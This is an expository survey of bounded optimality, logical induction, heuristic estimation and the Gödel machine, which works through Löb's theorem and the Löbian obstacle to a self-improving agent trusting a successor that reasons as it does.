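The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real people and firms have limited time and powers of deliberation, while economic theory usually assumed that they would find the best option. Simon studied satisficing, which means searching until an option reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then taking it. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000. Many people do behave like this, but a theory of good reasoning would also have to explain how the seller should choose that figure. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that one can calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that this leaves the rest of the reasoner's design fixed.

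In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. A type I reasoner picks the best action as if thinking took no time or effort. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player stops analysing a position when the likely benefit of another minute of thought is worth less than the minute.

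But it also takes time to work out which thoughts are worth having. An ideal type II chess program would examine exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best move within the time limit, and finding those lines is often harder than choosing a move. The program could use another procedure to decide how long to search for them, but this procedure would take time too, and so on without end. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for chess programs, which stops the regress but is far from optimal. The definition of type II rationality doesn't explain why a reasoner should settle for such a rule.

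### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Let M be a machine and E a set of possible environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average score of program l when it runs on M in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on M has a higher V.

Time passes in the environment while the program computes, so the program's score already reflects any time it spends computing, including time spent deciding what to compute. The program only has to run, because the designer does the optimising.

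No chess program can play the best possible move every time under tournament time limits, and one that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results against a given set of opponents. Such a program is called bounded-optimal, although nobody knows which one it is or could find it by trying them all. For a superintelligence on given hardware, bounded optimality is a tighter upper limit than AIXI, because some program on that hardware reaches it.

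Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for some very simple agents. In one example, an agent has three decision rules. Rule A takes 2 seconds and its decision is worth 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. The agent runs rules one after another until a deadline, then follows the best rule it has completed. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

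If the agent runs A, B and C in that order, A finishes after 2 seconds, B after 7, and C never finishes in time. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program's expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of other programs, and of the same programs on a machine twice as fast.

| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
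|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.25 | 0.435 |

On the original machine, the best program made from these rules has a value of 0.25, which running B alone achieves. On the faster machine, running C alone is best. An agent that upgrades its hardware may therefore need a different program.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network, with no extra hardware.

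Exact optimality is hard to prove for anything much more complicated, so they also defined a weaker property that ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above n₀

where V* is a program's worst score in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program needs at most a faster machine to match any rival.

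This looser standard lets a designer build one program for many deadlines. The program runs, in turn, the best programs for time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose the ideal program would act after t seconds. One of the time limits lies between t and 2t, and all the limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline, as long as the program receives a signal when it must stop. In general, though, the speedup factor k could be enormous, and the guarantee would then be of little use.

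### Uncertainty about logic

Bounded optimality is a standard for what a reasoner does, and it doesn't specify what the reasoner should believe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We may know exactly what program it runs and still not know what it will print. This is logical uncertainty, which we can remove just by thinking for longer, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed.

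Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because it gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Theorems follow from the axioms alone, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem, and each theorem must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2".

The usual argument for such rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. This standard is too strict for logical facts. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably offer to buy or sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7, even though anyone who has calculated it could make a guaranteed profit from the offer.

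In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested weakening the rules of probability so that B has to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has established that A implies B. That seems reasonable, but it gives no guidance on what to believe before then.

In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman started with the beliefs a reasoner would have after thinking forever. These beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they follow the usual rules of probability, with every theorem at probability 1 and every refutable statement at 0. Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim about numbers should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more cases, if the claim holds in every one.

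No program's beliefs can converge to ones that meet both of Gaifman's conditions. Such a reasoner would eventually become sure of every true claim that all numbers have some checkable property, then of the true general claims built from those, and so on through all of arithmetic. Arithmetic can define the set of statements that a given program settles on, even if the program revises its answers. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define the set of its own true statements, so no program settles on exactly those. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore kept coherence in the limit and gave up certainty about general claims.

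### Prices and traders

Their proposal weakens the Dutch book argument. A reasoner may lose money to someone who happens to know more, but no efficient betting strategy should be able to take unlimited money from it. They set this up as a stock market:

1. **Theorems.** A slow process publishes theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
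2. **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces orders to buy and sell each day at the listed prices. It has to write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the size of its orders has to vary continuously with the prices.
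4. **Net worth.** A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement. On day n a world is plausible if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader's cash and shares have some value in each plausible world.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

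Suppose a reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents a day until the theorem was published and gaining 50 cents a day without risk after that. The reasoner would therefore not be a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 buying ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is published, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The criterion therefore constrains even the prices of undecidable statements.

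The traders' orders have to be continuous because some statements are about the prices themselves. One example is "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one whenever it was 50 cents or more, it would profit at every price. If its orders have to change gradually as the price changes, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither.

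Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any such process of publishing theorems, some program is a logical inductor. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders and merges them into one big trader, including more of them each day. It caps each trader's losses, because otherwise one trader's losses could offset another's gains. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the big trader would make almost no trades. The big trader then never makes much money, so none of its members can exploit the market.

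### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs about logical inductors describe a trader that would get rich if the claim were false. For example, the price of each statement has to settle in the long run. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. Similar arguments show that the final prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

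More surprisingly, a logical inductor can assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. This happens with sequences of theorems that are easy to write down but hard to prove, such as "program Q prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" for each n, where Q is extremely slow and nobody can prove the general pattern. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof will take a million times longer to arrive. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these statements cheaply and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

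If no efficient method can predict which statements in a sequence are true, their price approaches the frequency with which they are true. Extremely distant digits of π are presumably unpredictable in this sense, so the probability of a 7 approaches 10%.

A logical inductor's final beliefs also predict sequences of bits at least as well as Solomonoff induction, up to a constant factor, and on some sequences they do better by an unbounded factor. Both the final beliefs and Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable.

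### Undecidable statements and trust in itself

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price approaches a value strictly between 0 and $1. A trader with $1 to spend could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would own unlimited shares for a total of $1. Because the statement is never refuted, there would always be a plausible world in which each share paid $1. Simpler statements stay further from the extremes. The final probability is at least a fixed constant times 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the statement.

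The 215-state machine halts only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that uses its axioms never becomes certain that the machine runs for ever. But for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the machine halting within f(n) steps approaches zero as n grows. So the inductor becomes almost sure that the machine won't halt within 2ⁿ steps, or even within a number of steps equal to an exponential tower of n tens.

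A logical inductor's probabilities for consistency claims follow the same pattern. An inductor that uses Peano arithmetic comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof of up to f(n) symbols, and it does the same for ZFC if ZFC is consistent. It also learns to recognise inconsistent systems long before anyone could find the contradictions. But the general claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, so its probability stays below 1 and isn't guaranteed to be high. Most mathematicians are much more confident than that. The gap arises because logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition on general claims.

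The reasoner could add consistency as an axiom. Conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a new statement produces a logical inductor for the enlarged system. But the theory gives no reason to prefer the new axiom to its negation, as long as both are consistent with the existing axioms.

Statements about the inductor's own prices don't lead to contradictions. For each day n, there is a statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the price on day n approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The previous section used a program that does the opposite of a reasoner's prediction to show that no program can be a perfect Bayesian. A logical inductor's probability that such a program prints 1 approaches one half, which is sensible for a reasoner that can't compute its own prices in advance.

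Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs. Roughly, for any probability p,

P(now) of A, given that P(later) of A is above p, is at least about p

If the inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 90%, it would already give that statement about 90% or more. On average, it doesn't expect its probabilities to rise or fall. Because of Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove the comparable claim that whatever it proves is true, but a logical inductor needs only high probabilities, not proofs.

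Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". "Strong" may overstate it, because the inequality behind this claim is approximate, holds only in the long run, and concerns the same algorithm at a later date, not a redesigned successor.

### Guarantees that arrive too late

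Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, because a trader could then work out the day's prices in advance and always bet on the right side of statements like the one about 80 cents. The reasoner must therefore do more computation than any trader it guards against, and the published algorithm is not designed to use time efficiently. It also cannot focus on the statements that matter for a decision, which is the problem Good and Simon started with.

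A more basic weakness is that the criterion applies only in the limit. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a finite profit from those days. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about its beliefs on any particular day. They prove that a reasoner can eventually have sensible opinions despite limited computation and incompleteness, but a real reasoner needs them within its lifetime.

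### Estimates from arguments that are not proofs

Mathematicians often have good reason to believe a statement long before anyone proves it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to make one common kind of reason precise. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the chance that both happen, and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

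The main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many twin primes. But x and x + 2 are not quite independent, since if one is odd, the other is too. Correcting for the known dependencies of this kind raises the estimate by about 30%.

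The same reasoning can go badly wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. It also predicts with near certainty that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. There is none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula. The chances of finding solutions among different numbers are therefore far from independent.

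Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. A similar argument, which treats odd and even numbers like coin flips, is the reason for thinking that the six-state machine Antihydra never halts.

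Where a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments, and always returns a best estimate. They list six properties it should have:

- its estimate of a known constant is that constant
- its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates
- it accepts ordinary proofs as arguments
- irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates
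- repeating or rearranging arguments doesn't change them either
- it treats quantities as independent unless some argument connects them

They knew of no estimator with all six. One difficulty is combining partial information, such as when judging whether three events all happen from information about each pair.

Christiano and colleagues want to know what makes the argument about twin primes good, and logical inductors don't explain this. Given the argument, a logical inductor would not automatically change its probability for the conjecture. It would come to rely on such arguments only after they had predicted many other results correctly.

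One conjecture is that every true mathematical statement has an argument that makes it at least plausible, even if it has no proof. In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find a heuristic explanation. An estimator is called sound if no set of arguments can push its estimate of a true statement towards zero and keep it there. If the conjecture is right, a superintelligent reasoner could hope to find some reason to believe even the truths that its axioms leave undecided.

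The estimator could not become confident of every true statement. Suppose that for each one, some set of arguments would make the estimator almost certain of it for good, whatever other arguments it was given. Let G be the statement "no set of arguments makes the estimator almost certain of G for good". If G were true, such arguments would exist, and G would be false. So G is false, and some arguments make the estimator almost certain of G for good. But the negation of G is then true, so other arguments make it almost certain of that for good. Given both sets at once, its estimates for G and its negation could not add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues give a version of this proof for a weaker property. That version fails, because an estimator that believes the longest argument has the weaker property. They know of no similar argument against soundness.

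The best results since then are for a narrow problem and come from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues also worked. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of a neural network with random weights over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. The paper instead calculates how the values in each layer are distributed, without running the network on any inputs. Its method tracks the averages of these values, how pairs of them vary together, and similar relationships among larger groups.

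They proved that for networks with a fixed number of layers and n units in each, the method reaches an average squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes a simplified kind of unit and applies when the required error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling over a wide range of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which a sample may miss altogether. But random weights have none of the structure that training produces, and the method works less well with many layers, so it is not the general estimator that Christiano and colleagues were looking for.

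### Betting on an open question

Standard decision theory requires an agent to know whether the Turing machine Antihydra halts before it can value a ticket that pays £100 if it does. A reasoner with limited time can value the ticket without knowing this. If odd and even numbers turn up like fair coin flips, the chance that the machine ever halts shrinks exponentially with the number of steps it has already run. The reasoner should be willing to sell the ticket for a pound, and it could change the price if it later noticed a pattern in the numbers.

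This would still be a good decision even if ZFC left the question undecided and the reasoner never found an answer. Two logical inductors with the same axioms can settle on different probabilities for an undecidable statement, and both can be coherent. But they will eventually agree on whether the machine halts within a stated number of steps, because running it for that many steps gives the answer.

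## The Gödel machine and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

A reasoner that bets on unproved statements will sometimes lose. That may be acceptable for a £100 ticket, but it is more worrying when the reasoner is replacing its own code, since a bad rewrite could spoil every later decision. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that would avoid this risk. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

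### How the machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The initial policy deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements. The designers also choose a utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher uses a formal system whose axioms describe the machine and its situation.

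| Subject of the axioms | What they state |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory from one time step to the next |
| Rewards | What computing steps and actions cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment |
| Environment | Whatever the designers know about how the world responds, possibly only as a range of probabilities |
| Mathematics | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
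| Initial state | What the memory held at the start, including the code of the proof searcher itself |
| Utility | The overall goal |

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own text. The searcher can also add observations to a proof, such as the contents of part of the memory at a certain time, so it doesn't have to deduce everything from the initial state.

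The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, which avoids going through every possible text. Each program has a probability, higher for shorter programs, and gets roughly that share of the running time. If a program with a probability of one in a thousand can write a useful proof in a million steps, the searcher will have that proof within a few billion steps. But a particular 300-bit program has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so it may never run. The machine may later speed up its own searcher, but it has to use the original, slower searcher to find that speed-up.

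The searcher tries to prove a statement of the following form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of keeping the present code at time t

Once it has a proof, the machine waits until time t and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. It won't adopt a utility function that gives rewards for nothing, because the target theorem uses the current function to measure utility.

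Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite worth 10 that would prevent any further rewrites, and would find one worth 100 the next day. Keeping the present code continues the search, so it is worth about 100, and the target theorem for the rewrite worth 10 is false. The machine therefore switches only if switching is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later, which is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem.

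The theorem assumes that the formal system is consistent, but the argument works only if the target theorem is true. The system therefore also has to be sound in what it proves about utility. If the designers got the axioms about the environment wrong, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful without contradicting itself. "Globally optimal" is relative to the initial searcher. If the searcher would find nothing else in the machine's lifetime, even a tiny improvement counts as globally optimal.

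### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time or memory. One can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves that any change to itself would be useful. He is less worried by Rice's theorem, which concerns a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs, because a real machine deals with only a limited number of events.

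He adds that humans can't do much either when a rewrite has no proof of usefulness. This seems wrong, since engineers constantly adopt methods that have done well in tests but have not been proved to work. A participant in *AI reflection problem*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The machine could not even tentatively justify using RSA without a proof that it is unbreakable, and nobody has one. Another comment explains that the machine can weigh probabilities about its environment but not about mathematical statements it has not settled, so it has no way to handle logical uncertainty.

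### A proof of Löb's theorem

A more specific difficulty arises when a rewrite produces a program that will also act on proofs. To approve the rewrite, the machine would need grounds for relying on proofs that don't exist yet. Löb's 1955 theorem severely limits what a formal system can prove about its own trustworthiness.

Let T be a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, that can reason about its own proofs. We write □P for "T proves P" and A → B for "A implies B". The three conditions behind Gödel's second theorem then become:

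- **(a)** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **(b)** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **(c)** T proves □A → □□A.

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The puzzle arises because the sentence refers to its own truth. Arithmetic can't define its own truth, but it can define provability, so Löb used a statement L that T proves to be equivalent to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P".

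Assume that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
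9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". Since T refutes "0 = 1", □P → P then amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", or equivalently, "T is consistent". If T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

The theorem is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept that if it proves the program Antihydra halts, then Antihydra halts. But Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional only if it also proves that Antihydra halts, and Antihydra almost certainly never halts.

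For each particular text t, T can still prove "if t is a proof of P, then P". If t is a proof of P, then T proves P and therefore the conditional. If t is not, T proves that it isn't, and the conditional again follows. Some participants in the 2011 discussion hoped to avoid Löb's theorem this way, but others replied that the machine needs one statement covering every text its successor might produce, and that statement is equivalent to □P → P.

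### Why an agent cannot approve a successor like itself

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes a simplified version of the Gödel machine. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof in T that this action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if it is invalid.

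Suppose the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design, which also relies on proofs in T but has a better suggester. We can assume that the successor's default action is no worse than the agent's own. There is then an obvious argument for the change:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
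2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the successor's action will be at least as good as its default, and therefore at least as good as the agent's.

We would accept this argument if we trusted T, but the agent has to carry it out within T. If T proved the second step for statements of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", then by Löb's theorem it would prove all of those statements, even for the most destructive actions. A system such as ZFC, if it is sound, doesn't prove the second step, so the agent cannot approve a successor that we can see is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with describing this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle.

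The obstacle blocks the natural argument for the change, but not every argument. The agent could still approve a successor that follows a fixed list of actions, because it can check each one beforehand. But it cannot justify leaving open-ended decisions to a successor that reasons as it does, at least not with the argument that would convince us.

Too much trust would also be harmful. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it trusts its later proofs, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that relies on ZFC can't complete this argument, so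 it presses the button at once.

### The mailing-list debate of October 2004

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky (2004) had raised the problem in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, a thread on the mailing lists SL4 and AGI. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that to switch to a new proof verifier, a Gödel machine would have to prove that if the new verifier accepts P, then P is true.

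Two people replied that this was asking too much. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested proving that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old one would also have accepted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought the point of a new theorem prover was speed, so the machine only had to show that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the old one. Löb's theorem does not prevent either proof.

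Yudkowsky answered that Schmidhuber's target theorem requires higher utility, and that doing the same thing faster is not always better. If the initial policy repeatedly presses a button that gives someone a painful electric shock, a rewrite that doubles its speed doubles the number of shocks. The same objection applies to one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which he thinks may be easy to prove worthwhile. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and to show that in general, the machine would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

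Yudkowsky then proposed a repair in which the machine would use the target theorem for most of its code but a separate test for the verifier. The test would accept a new verifier only if the old one would accept all the same proofs. He didn't much like this solution, because some parts, such as the connection between the verifier and everything else, would have to stay fixed, whereas Schmidhuber had claimed that the machine could rewrite all of itself. In another message, which Fidika (2004) quotes, Yudkowsky added that it was unclear how the machine would judge a new verifier to be *better* than the old one.

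Adding an assumption of trust allows the machine only one rewrite. Let Theory-1 be Theory-0 plus the axiom that Theory-0 is consistent. According to the message Fidika quotes, a machine that used Theory-1 would write a successor that used Theory-0, and this successor could approve no further rewrites.

Wei Dai then suggested choosing the initial axioms so that the machine could prove a new verifier useful only by proving it equivalent to the old one and faster. In a reply of 22 October, Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do that, and said he knew of no formal system for reasoning about the expected utility of a program that itself proves theorems. Nobody supplied one in these messages. The designers could add the axiom that an equivalent but faster verifier is an improvement. This axiom would be true of a machine that worked well but false of the one that gave shocks, and the machine could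 not tell which it was. Adding it might still be sensible, but the machine would then depend on its designers' judgement. Wei Dai conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not fix mistakes in its own axioms.

Goertzel saw the missed improvements as a weakness of any AI based on proving theorems, and suggested using an inconsistent or paraconsistent system instead. In a paraconsistent system, a contradiction doesn't let you prove everything. Yudkowsky liked paraconsistency as a safety feature but pointed out that inconsistent systems have no tendency to prove useful or true things. Paraconsistency also isn't enough to avoid Löb's theorem, because the ten-line proof above never uses negation. To avoid the theorem, the system would also have to give up some of the usual rules about "implies" or about provability.

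Fidika considered a different problem, in which an AI is asked for the first string of n bits that no program shorter than n bits can print. If n is larger than the combined length of the AI and the question, any answer is wrong, because the AI together with the question is a shorter program that prints it. As with Legg's bound on predictors, the AI cannot escape this by rewriting its own code. Fidika concluded that an AI generally lacks the complexity to recognise an improvement. That conclusion is too broad, since the argument concerns only one unusual problem that few people would need an AI to solve.

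Ames (2004) raised the most basic objection, which is that people avoid the problem by accepting a reasonable level of doubt. Ames argued that only a demand for complete proof causes trouble, and that a machine working in the real world has to check its ideas against reality anyway. This is a good objection to the Gödel machine as a practical design. Logical inductors now give it some mathematical support, since they rely on their later beliefs without proving them correct.

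But Ames was too optimistic in claiming that any doubt, however small, removes the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system based on probabilities, which Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same problem with the button. Tests also have limits because, as Schmidhuber notes, measuring a policy's value over the rest of a machine's life would use up that life. Shorter tests still provide useful evidence, and recent programs named after the Gödel machine, such as the one in Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, rely on them instead of proofs.

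### Would the machine ever make its first rewrite?

One participant in the 2011 discussion thought people were focusing too much on Löb's theorem, and asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. The target theorem compares a rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. This comparison ensures that the rewrite is good, but it also makes the theorem hard to prove.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left to run, can get a reward of at most 1 per step, and gets nothing while it searches. If pressing a lever always gives a reward of 1, the machine can easily prove that it should start pressing now, because no plan can do better and any delay loses reward. The participant and Schmidhuber both gave similar examples.

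But suppose the lever gives a reward of only 0.6 per step. Pressing it from now on would earn 600, while a program that earned 1 per step would earn 900 even if the searcher took another 100 steps to find it. To justify stopping the search and pressing the lever, the machine would have to prove that the searcher is unlikely to find such a program in time. It could work this out by running the searcher, but then it would be continuing the search. An inconsistent formal system proves everything, so for a machine with an endless life, a proof that the searcher will *never* find a certain theorem would also prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

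Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. A rewrite that presses the lever but leaves the searcher unchanged might lead to much the same later rewrites as the present code, so the machine might only need to compare pressing the lever with not pressing it. Neither he nor the participants in the discussion established how often such shortcuts would be available. The machine might therefore fail to improve itself for reasons that have little to do with Löb's theorem.

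The same participant suggested a simpler design, in which a fixed program M searches for proofs and replaces only a second program, O, which acts on the world. M would find many easy improvements to O without relying on any proofs but its own. But O might damage the hardware M runs on, and to allow for this, M would again have to reason about itself. M would also face the Löbian obstacle if it were to install an O that used the same axioms as M to rewrite itself.

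### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real machine can only read proofs up to some limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that a version of the theorem still holds under such a limit, so the limit alone does not remove the obstacle.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough (typically, anything that grows faster than log k will do). Suppose that T proves, for all k at once:

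if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)

Then beyond some value of k, T proves p(k) for every k.

The proof follows the same steps as the ten lines above but counts characters. If "A → B" has a proof of a characters and A has one of b characters, then B has a proof of at most a + b characters plus a constant. Writing down the number k takes about log k characters. Proving that a proof of a given length exists also takes space, which Critch expects to be roughly proportional to that length. For each k, the self-referential statement at the centre of the argument therefore has a proof whose length is at most roughly a constant plus a multiple of log k. This is within the limit when k is large, so a limit on proof length blocks Löb's argument only if it is too small for the argument to fit.

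Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that, like the two copies of the self-predicting agent, must either cooperate with its opponent or betray it. FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays the opponent if it doesn't.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if its limit k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for all k from FairBot's code alone, and by Critch's theorem it then proves p(k) for every large enough k. The result is surprising because it looks as if each program will wait for the other until both give up and betray. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none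 of them got the right answer for the right reason.

Earlier results of this kind used proofs of unlimited length, and MIRI recalls that some readers doubted that all of them would carry over to finite computations. Critch wrote in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness". He also suspected that something similar could happen in neural networks that reason abstractly, but said this was much harder to make precise.

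Critch's theorem is about a single proof that covers every limit k, so it does not stop an agent from approving a successor with one fixed limit. Suppose the successor reads only proofs of up to n characters. The agent could search all texts of that length in advance. For any given statement P, it would find either a valid proof, in which case T proves P, or no proof. In both cases T proves "if P has a proof of at most n characters, then P". But this search would take a number of steps exponential in n. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that there are far shorter proofs that T has no proof of a contradiction in up to n characters, although their length must still grow with n. An agent could therefore approve such a successor in principle, but it would need a longer proof if the successor could read longer proofs.

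## Proposed ways for a reasoner to trust its successor

An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by starting with stronger axioms than its successor will use. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true, as in Feferman's progressions. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because it can see from the successor's code that the successor will act only on proofs in T₄, and the agent's axioms imply that those proofs are reliable.

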